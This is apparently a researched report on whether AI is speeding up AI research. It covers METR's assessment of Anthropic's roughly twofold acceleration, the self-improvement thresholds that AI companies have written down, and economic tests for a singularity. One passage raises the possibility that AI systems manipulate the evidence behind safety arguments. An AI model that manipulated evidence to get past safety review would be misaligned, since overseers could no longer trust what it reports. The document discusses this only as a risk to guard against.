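To avoid mistaking noise for a change in trend, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. One of the curves was hyperbolic, meaning it reaches infinity by a fixed date, but two separate straight lines predicted the data better. So far, the public record looks more like a single speed-up than growth that keeps getting faster.

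Epoch links the near doubling in the speed of AI progress to reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering it. People developed that method when AI systems wrote very little of the laboratories' code, so AI did little to cause the acceleration.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public data lag behind the models companies have trained. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR reported on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, the codenames Anthropic shared with METR. METR's assessment includes these models, so it could reflect a change that Epoch's series can't yet show.

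METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

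Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes METR's list of the records it could use. They included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the credit particular employees received for advances, and spending on running agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025.

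| Estimate | Recent growth compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | Around 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The second row, from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), deserves as much attention as the first. A 95% interval allows for chance variation within one chosen method, but not for the possibility that another reasonable method would give a different answer. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

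The estimate also depends on the newest models. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it added models that Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz thinks that someone could still argue from the public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

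METR writes that most of the staff on the project now think a doubling is likely, but that disagreements remained after they had seen the internal evidence. Their conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and a way to grade the result. They are less sure how far it applies to messier tasks.

### What caused the speed-up

METR says it is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it could check whether compute growth sped up around October 2025. A company that starts adding chips more quickly will improve its models more quickly, even if its researchers are no more productive. Steady growth in compute can't explain a change of pace, because it was already adding to progress in the earlier period.

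This is METR's firmest claim about causes, but it doesn't rule out several other causes. Anthropic may have hired better people, come across an unusually productive line of research, or run more experiments with compute that doesn't count as training. METR's guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its public argument is that training compute is not the cause, and that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI use having doubled the pace. Anthropic redacted the rest of the reasoning, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the full report.

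If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, and other causes alone would have raised it to between 1.1 and 1.2. METR doesn't apply the 80% to the whole period. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. This fits what outsiders believed at the time. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written in spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI had made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year, far too little to double the pace of progress. So the acceleration seems to have started for other reasons, with AI becoming the main cause during 2026. That is possible, but it is more complicated than "AI doubled the speed of progress", and the other causes could fade.

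METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It says it is not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times over eleven weeks as more detailed information came in.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

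Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

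His agreement adds little independent support, because Anthropic and METR worked from the same records. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate in August was already just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. An outsider's best reason to believe the doubling is that METR had no financial stake in the answer and, by Mowshowitz's account, had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

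### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report far more than a doubling in their own work.

| When | Model | Self-reported productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 times |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | About 12 times |

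The first two figures appear in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and the last two in The Indian Express' account of METR's report. A twelvefold uplift and a 1.9-fold acceleration can both be true.

One possibility is that the uplift applies to only part of the work. By the formula for partial automation, speeding up half of a job twelvefold makes the whole job 1.85 times as fast, and speeding up 52% of it by the same factor makes it 1.9 times as fast. An engineer may write code twelve times as fast but still spend as long as before in meetings and waiting for training runs.

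The employees may instead mean that they get twelve times as much done overall. Even then, models would not improve twelve times as fast, because their improvement depends on more than research labour. Cotra conversely considers how much labour uplift it would take to double the pace of progress.

Cotra starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on training compute and on software, meaning the algorithms that make good use of the compute. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. Doubling the total to four while compute still contributes one requires three units from software, so software progress must triple. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute stays fixed, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Allowing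 for other assumptions about software, Cotra estimates a range of 4 to 9 times as much labour.

She then raises this figure to about 10, because a laboratory that has been moving faster for several months has also used up its easy ideas faster. She finds that this fits the twelvefold self-reports surprisingly well. A tenfold uplift in her sense is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way.

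The result depends heavily on the acceleration the calculation starts from. The table keeps the assumption that compute and software contributed equally, but leaves out the adjustment for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
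| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR finds all four values of the overall pace plausible, so its report is compatible with an uplift of either 3 or 25. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the employees' 12 could easily be a coincidence. Her estimate also depends on the assumption about experiments. If labour and compute substitute for each other less easily, with an elasticity of 0.8 instead of 1, her range of 4 to 9 becomes about 5 to 14.

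### How far to trust the self-reports

METR treats the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence because it comes from informal Slack polls that employees answered with little effort, and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's gain. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging how much they help. For this reason, Todd doubts the absolute size of the self-reported figures, but accepts that their growth is meaningful.

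Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, proposes a more precise question, which is whether Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which employees had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. An employee who says "four times" after watching an agent write a program in minutes may not have that comparison in mind. In April, Greenblatt thought a true fourfold speed-up was very unlikely.

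Merged code provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day has risen eightfold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, the uplift from coding agents alone must be more than 2 times. Some of his colleagues disagree.

To illustrate his reasoning, suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and every unit of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding became instantaneous, she could spend all her time on the other work and would produce at most twice as much research, with twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would therefore mean either that the proportions are not fixed, and researchers have found useful ways to replace other work with code, or that much of the new code is worth less than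 the old. One reply to Kwa describes the second possibility from experience, saying that a team can now test more product ideas for less money but finds good ones about as often as before. The code counts alone don't show which possibility explains Anthropic's increase.

### If the pace keeps rising

Cotra calls METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. If AI has made researchers ten times as fast, better models should soon make them even faster, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also reads the report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

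Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion but was less surprised by the report. He considers its findings consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had already said, and changed his views only slightly. He thinks progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

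Greenblatt's earlier estimates were much lower. In his spring essay, he put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, and Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These estimates are roughly consistent, since a labour uplift of 1.6 raises the overall pace by about 13% on the assumptions behind the last table. METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, though its lower plausible value of 1.3 is at the top of that range. Greenblatt had also written that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe in a fourfold uplift, and a true doubling caused by AI would imply at least that much. He has since helped Cotra with the modelling for her essay.

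Both "naive" extrapolations assume that each improvement in the models brings another large gain in research speed, and that those gains produce better models about as readily as before. METR did not measure either link directly. In its July note, it called the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the loop.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

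Some of the measured acceleration may come from a low starting point. METR lists as a limitation of its work that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In an invented example, Anthropic's models gain 10 points a year while the field as a whole gains 14. If Anthropic's pace then rises to 19 points a year, that is 1.9 times its old pace but less than 1.4 times the field's, so part of the increase is Anthropic catching up with the field's pace.

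METR's own estimate with all developers included is also 1.4, and Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considers for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' tuning could then hide a real acceleration, and 1.9 would be the better estimate. Nothing in the public version of the report shows which explanation is correct.

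The index may also measure the kind of work where progress is fastest. AECI relies on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and companies use reinforcement learning to train their models on such tasks, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. An Associated Press report carried by NewsBreak contrasts these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define, where the acceleration may not apply. If a laboratory became twice as fast at improving models on gradable problems but no faster at improving their research judgement, METR would have measured the speedup correctly, but the loop would still depend on people for research judgement.

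In September, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that AI progress had not accelerated. On his reading, the scores of OpenAI's models had stayed flat on tasks taken from the company's real research. This challenges the case for a loop at its weakest point, because models that get better at benchmarks but not at research can't speed up their own development much. But Naam was writing about OpenAI, and before METR published its results from Anthropic's unreleased models. Pass-or-fail scoring can also produce flat scores, because a model may help researchers far more than its predecessor did and still fail most of the tasks.

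METR's figure may also be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and says the index has at times understated how fast models' real-world effects were growing. Its estimate is also an average over a year, so if AI's contribution was small in late 2025 and large by October 2026, the pace at the end of that period was higher than the average.

AI progress seems to have accelerated at one company, though this is uncertain. The doubling is less certain, because the estimate falls to 1.4 with a different set of models and to 1.1 with a different method. Outsiders have little beyond METR's statements to show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

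### Why one doubling does not show a self-sustaining loop

In 2024, progress on Epoch's index nearly doubled in speed, then stayed at the new rate for two years. Companies had found a better way to train models, but they did not go on to find equally large improvements every few months. Anthropic's progress could likewise speed up once and then hold steady if agents have given its researchers a large one-time gain that later models extend only slightly.

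Suppose one laboratory gains 10 points in the first year, 19 in the second and 19 in the third, while another gains 10, 19 and 36. Only the second laboratory has a loop that is speeding up, but the two records are identical after two years. METR's comparison of one period with another resembles those two-year records, so it can't distinguish between the two cases.

Human effort was also growing, because Anthropic kept adding staff as well as chips. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating without these additions. METR measured the company's pace while it was making them, and reports that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so the result can't show what would happen if people contributed less.

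Even so, sustaining a doubled pace would be difficult. Suppose r is 1 and research input and software efficiency both triple every year. If software progress doubles in speed, efficiency grows ninefold a year, and because ideas get harder to find, research input has to grow ninefold as well. Growth in people and chips provides a factor of three, so AI has to provide another factor of three each year. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, AI's uplift to labour must grow ninefold a year to keep progress from slowing again.

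Employees' self-reported uplift rose from 2 to 12 between February and October. That growth would be fast enough to sustain the faster pace if they were right about the relative increase, even if the figures themselves were wrong. If the uplift levels off, the pace should drift back towards the old one, even if the agents remain as useful as they are now. Several more years at twice the old speed would be good evidence that AI's contribution was still growing. Evidence that the loop was speeding up would require the pace to increase further while staff and compute grew no faster than before.

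## The self-improvement thresholds that AI companies have written down

A company can decide how much AI self-improvement calls for extra precautions without defining a singularity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that sets such levels in advance. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its level, based on models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model had not reached that level.

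### The definitions

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated AI R&D through either replacement or acceleration. Replacement means that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what the staff cost. Acceleration means that AI progress has become twice as fast, plausibly because AI now does much of the research.

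OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two, uplift and autonomy. The table uses OpenAI's wording from April 2025 and DeepMind's from February 2025. Companies change these documents often, so the details may differ now. DeepMind has since revised its framework, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

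| Level | Test of ability | Test of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D (either test is enough) | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers, at up to five times their cost | Progress at twice the baseline pace, observed or expected, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
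| OpenAI, Critical (either test is enough) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Google DeepMind, uplift | None | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast, through the use of AI |
| Google DeepMind, autonomy | AI could fully automate any Google team working on improving AI, at about the same cost | None |

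OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold increase in the pace of progress, while Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, which is entirely below OpenAI's level. The two thresholds differ even more in the research labour they require. On Cotra's simple assumptions, doubling the pace takes nine times as much labour, and raising it fivefold takes 81 times as much.

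The High level is much easier to reach, but it is vague. OpenAI attached no number to it, so people have to judge whether the company's "automated research intern" helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would.

Anthropic's capability threshold used to be lower. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in 2025 that stronger protections would apply once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. A model could do that years before it could replace the entire research staff. The current policy has no intermediate threshold, though Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements.

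### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the pace of AI progress means. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two years of progress in one would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. So doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done.

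The February 2026 wording left this difference unclear. It referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers noted could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, which it called a minor update. The two readings differ greatly, because on Cotra's assumptions doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 21%. Anthropic's employees were already reporting a twofold productivity gain in February, so if the rule had been about productivity, the company would have reached the threshold, by their estimates, in the month it published the rule.

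The result also depends on the baseline. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Without the second condition, a company could mistake the arrival of reasoning models for the start of self-improvement. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, when AI still contributed little to research. The recent pace of 16 points a year is already double the earlier pace, but it would have to reach 30 to double the later one.

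The last two conditions are looser. It has to be "plausible" that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend has to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The low standard of "plausible" suits a warning, since a company that waited for proof of the cause might have no time left to prepare. The condition about further acceleration comes closest to describing a self-reinforcing loop, but it is also the hardest to check because a single doubling doesn't show whether another will follow.

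### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Anthropic judged in its August risk report that it had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that AI progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

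METR read the unredacted version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was accurate because that figure is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed how close to 2 it was. ETV Bharat reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

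The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to measure. METR's later estimate of 1.9, from a larger set of models, has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If errors are about equally likely in either direction, a central estimate of 1.97 means the true figure had almost an even chance of being above 2. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. They may have doubted that the other conditions were met. The baseline could have been too low, for example, or AI's share of the credit too small.

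Anthropic then amended its prospectus twice. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* dates the original filing to 26 October and the first amendment to 2 November. In the first amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a phrase Cotra also quotes. In the second, on 10 November, it announced a "determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

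Zinner's article, which lists a bot as its co-author, is the source for the determination and the figure of 1.97. Zinner quotes the filing and links to it, which makes an outright error less likely. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The filing and the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In the documentation, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. But a threshold for the pace of progress applies to a series of models, so the series can meet it without any one model having a particular capability.

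Anthropic told investors its conclusion before publishing its reasoning. Sam McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer who oversees the policy, had promised on 5 November to share Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against the threshold. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

A company has a legal reason to overstate dangers in a prospectus, because investors can sue more easily over a risk it left out than over one that never materialised. That incentive explains "may imminently meet" better than it explains the later statement. Anthropic could have kept the warning and left out the determination, which has consequences under its own policy.

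### Deciding on a forecast

Anthropic allows itself to act on what it expects because most of the evidence arrives late. At 15 points a year, the best score on Epoch's index rises by 1.25 points a month, so if the pace doubles, the score gains an extra 1.25 points on the old trend each month. A model's rating can easily be off by 3.5 points, half the width of Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, so the extra progress stays within the margin of error for almost three months. If new research also takes four months to become a finished, tested model, the company first sees a clear sign about seven months after its research sped up. By then, the faster research may have gone into two more models.

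Anthropic warned in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time.

A company can get earlier evidence by tracking how many efficiency gains its researchers find in small experiments, how much work its agents finish, or how much faster its staff think they have become. These early signs are less reliable than the late ones, because gains found in small experiments don't always hold at full scale and people misjudge how much AI helps them. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes both kinds of sign. It labels the superhuman research agent a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up a lagging one, and either is enough to meet the definition.

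Outsiders have a much harder time checking a decision based on a forecast. METR could examine the acceleration already visible in Anthropic's data, and it disagreed with the public account. Nobody can examine a forecast that way until the forecast period ends. Anthropic has not told investors which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it. Its redactions also kept METR from discussing "forecasts of metrics for future models".

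Anthropic could solve part of this problem by publishing the AECI score it expects its best model to have by next summer. Outsiders could then compare the prediction with the result, and rivals would learn little from it about how to reach that score. But they would learn roughly how far ahead Anthropic expects to be, which may be reason enough for the company to keep the prediction private.

Anthropic also wrote the definition, holds the data and decides whether it has met the test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he has found the leading companies' risk reports enlightening and sometimes embarrassing for the companies. He worries that any of them could game such a report, and points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with a Californian law, SB 53, alongside the policy it actually follows. Anthropic said it had met the threshold even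 though METR's staff were leaning towards the view that it hadn't as recently as July, so there is no sign that it used its discretion to delay the announcement. It might be more tempted to delay if crossing the threshold required it to stop work.

### What a crossing requires

Anthropic's policy does not require the company to stop when a threshold is crossed. Anthropic promises to do ambitious security research and to record all critical AI development activity, with AI systems searching the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI. It also plans systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and an internal team that is better at finding ways round its safeguards than all its outside bug-bounty participants combined. It will publish risk reports on all of this and have at least one independent expert body review them.

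Several of these are goals for Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* therefore describes the commitment at this threshold as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that Anthropic planned to have taken serious steps by the time it reached the threshold. If so, the work was meant to be well advanced by 10 November, but the filing does not show whether it was.

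Anthropic separately lists what it thinks every leading developer should do at this point. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that no group, even one backed by a powerful state, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. The developer should make the same case about its own insiders, up to the chief executive, and show that its models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic adds that AI systems may by then have done much of the research behind these arguments, so reviewers should consider whether the systems manipulated the evidence.

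Anthropic will not promise to meet these standards alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but it now says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in some circumstances.

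The one strict procedural duty, a full external review, may not apply yet. Anthropic must have this review whenever a risk report is significantly redacted and covers "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the automated R&D threshold. But Anthropic based its determination that it has met the threshold on future models and the overall pace, and it says its newest released model has not crossed. On a literal reading, Anthropic has met the threshold without having any model that triggers the review. It may commission one anyway, as it did with the August report.

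On 30 November, Anthropic adopted a measure that isn't on its list. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that each new frontier model must now wait 14 days before it can work on improving future models. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. In Ord's terms, Anthropic's wait sets a minimum generation time, which allows at most 26 generations a year and so keeps growth from reaching infinity. The effect is small for now, because adding 14 days to a three-month cycle lengthens it by about 15%, and older models can keep working in the meantime.

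OpenAI's April 2025 framework was stricter as written. The High level required strong security controls, and the Critical level required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection, so it shared Anthropic's worry about acting alone. DeepMind recommended tighter protection against model theft at both of its levels, and stricter protection for autonomy than for uplift.

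### How far these thresholds are from Good's and Vinge's

A model that passed Anthropic's test of replacing all its researchers, or OpenAI's test of a superhuman research scientist, would probably be able to start Good's explosion, which depends only on the ability to design better machines. Good's explosion starts with a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, whereas a model could pass Anthropic's test and still be poor at running a school or negotiating a treaty.

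The test that Anthropic says it has met is further from what Good described. A laboratory could double its pace with tools that make its staff more productive, while people still choose every problem and approve every result. Experts at a 2025 CSET workshop disagreed about whether AI's growing role in research leads to runaway progress or is "a mundane extension of existing software tools", and a doubling is compatible with either view. Twenty days after the filing, Amodei wrote that models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but that they could "in the near future".

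Vinge's singularity is the point where people's models of the future stop working. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic describes something closer to this when it warns that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its own research as Claude takes over more of it. But Anthropic declared the threshold met because it believes it can predict how good its next models will be, and by Vinge's definition nobody could make that prediction from inside a singularity.

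## Whether the wider economy shows a singularity

If a singularity is a break in the pace of change for society, it should eventually show in what the economy produces, what people earn and what companies invest in, even though a laboratory can double its pace of progress before anyone outside notices. By the autumn of 2026, official figures for the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, showed no such break.

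### How fast growth would have to be

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus dates the start of an economic singularity to when growth passes 20% a year. At that rate, output would double every 3.8 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2). According to Jones in *AI and Our Economic Future*, US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and at that rate output takes 35 years to double.

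The 20% figure is a convention, and a much smaller change would still be historic. Growth of 4% a year, kept up for decades, would halve the doubling time to about 18 years. But people could still plan their lives around it, so it would not be a singularity in Vinge's sense.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Fast progress in computing doesn't by itself make the economy grow faster. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, yet productivity growth did not take off. Consumers need physical goods such as food, and companies need labour, energy and materials as well as information.

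The outcome depends on how readily people replace other things with information as it gets cheaper, which economists again measure with an elasticity of substitution. If the price of computing falls by 10% a year relative to everything else and the elasticity is 1.25, people buy so much more computing that its share of spending rises from 2% to about 2.6% in ten years. With any elasticity above 1, the fast-improving part of the economy eventually dominates and raises overall growth. With an elasticity of 0.75, computing's share instead falls to about 1.6%, and with any value below 1 the fast-improving part keeps shrinking as a share of the economy until its further progress has little effect on overall growth.

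Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, but wages also soar, because total income grows so much that even the workers' small share is large.

This gave him six signs to look for in production, and he added one for consumption. He checked them against US data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014.

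| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly | No |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949, with a slight decline | No |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Yes |
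| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, at a rising rate | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% after 2000 | No |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | No |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises towards 100% | It rose from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth rises | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% after 2000 | No |

(Information capital here means information-processing equipment plus intellectual property, such as software and research.)

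Even the two signs that passed were changing slowly. In the simulation, growth crosses 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus calculated that, if the trend since 2000 continued, the United States would reach that point around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", but called this conclusion tentative and invited others to keep running the tests.

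Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces because so many of its services are free. Nordhaus estimated that the time Americans spent online for personal purposes was worth about $135 billion in 2015, or 0.7% of GDP. Including it would have raised productivity growth over the previous twenty years by only 0.04 percentage points a year, so free services were far too small to hide a singularity.

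### The same tests in 2026

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) covers figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on 5 November for American businesses outside farming. It reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour would double in 32 years at the newer rate, compared with 47 years at the older one.

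This is an improvement, but the timing doesn't fit AI well. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised figures as 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so productivity growth slowed while AI agents were spreading. Single quarters are weak evidence either way. In August, the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, and three months later the bureau raised it to 2.1%. Output per hour is also an easier test to pass than the one Nordhaus ran, since it rises when a company just buys more machines for each worker.

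Capital's share of income meets Nordhaus's test more clearly than it did in 2015. Labour received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counted the rest as capital's share, which makes it 47%. At the pace he used, 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%, though this estimate is rough because his series isn't identical to this one. The rise began long before today's AI, and some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement errors.

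Wages fail the test. In Nordhaus's simulation, they grow ever faster while labour's share shrinks. Labour's share did shrink in 2026, but hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year after inflation, about half as fast as output per hour. That combination could happen for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

National labor data show no sign that machines are making workers unnecessary. Hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year, and in September layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million while there were 7.5 million job openings. But losses in one group can be too small to show up in national totals. Anthropic has cut the junior share of its technical hires by two-thirds, and national employment would hardly change even if every software company did the same.

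Information capital's share is the figure most likely to change early, because AI companies buy chips and buildings before they sell anything made with them. But a rise would not show whether that spending had paid off.

### From written code to used software

AI should affect software before most other industries, since programmers started using it early and it writes code well. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

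| Stage of work | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 times |
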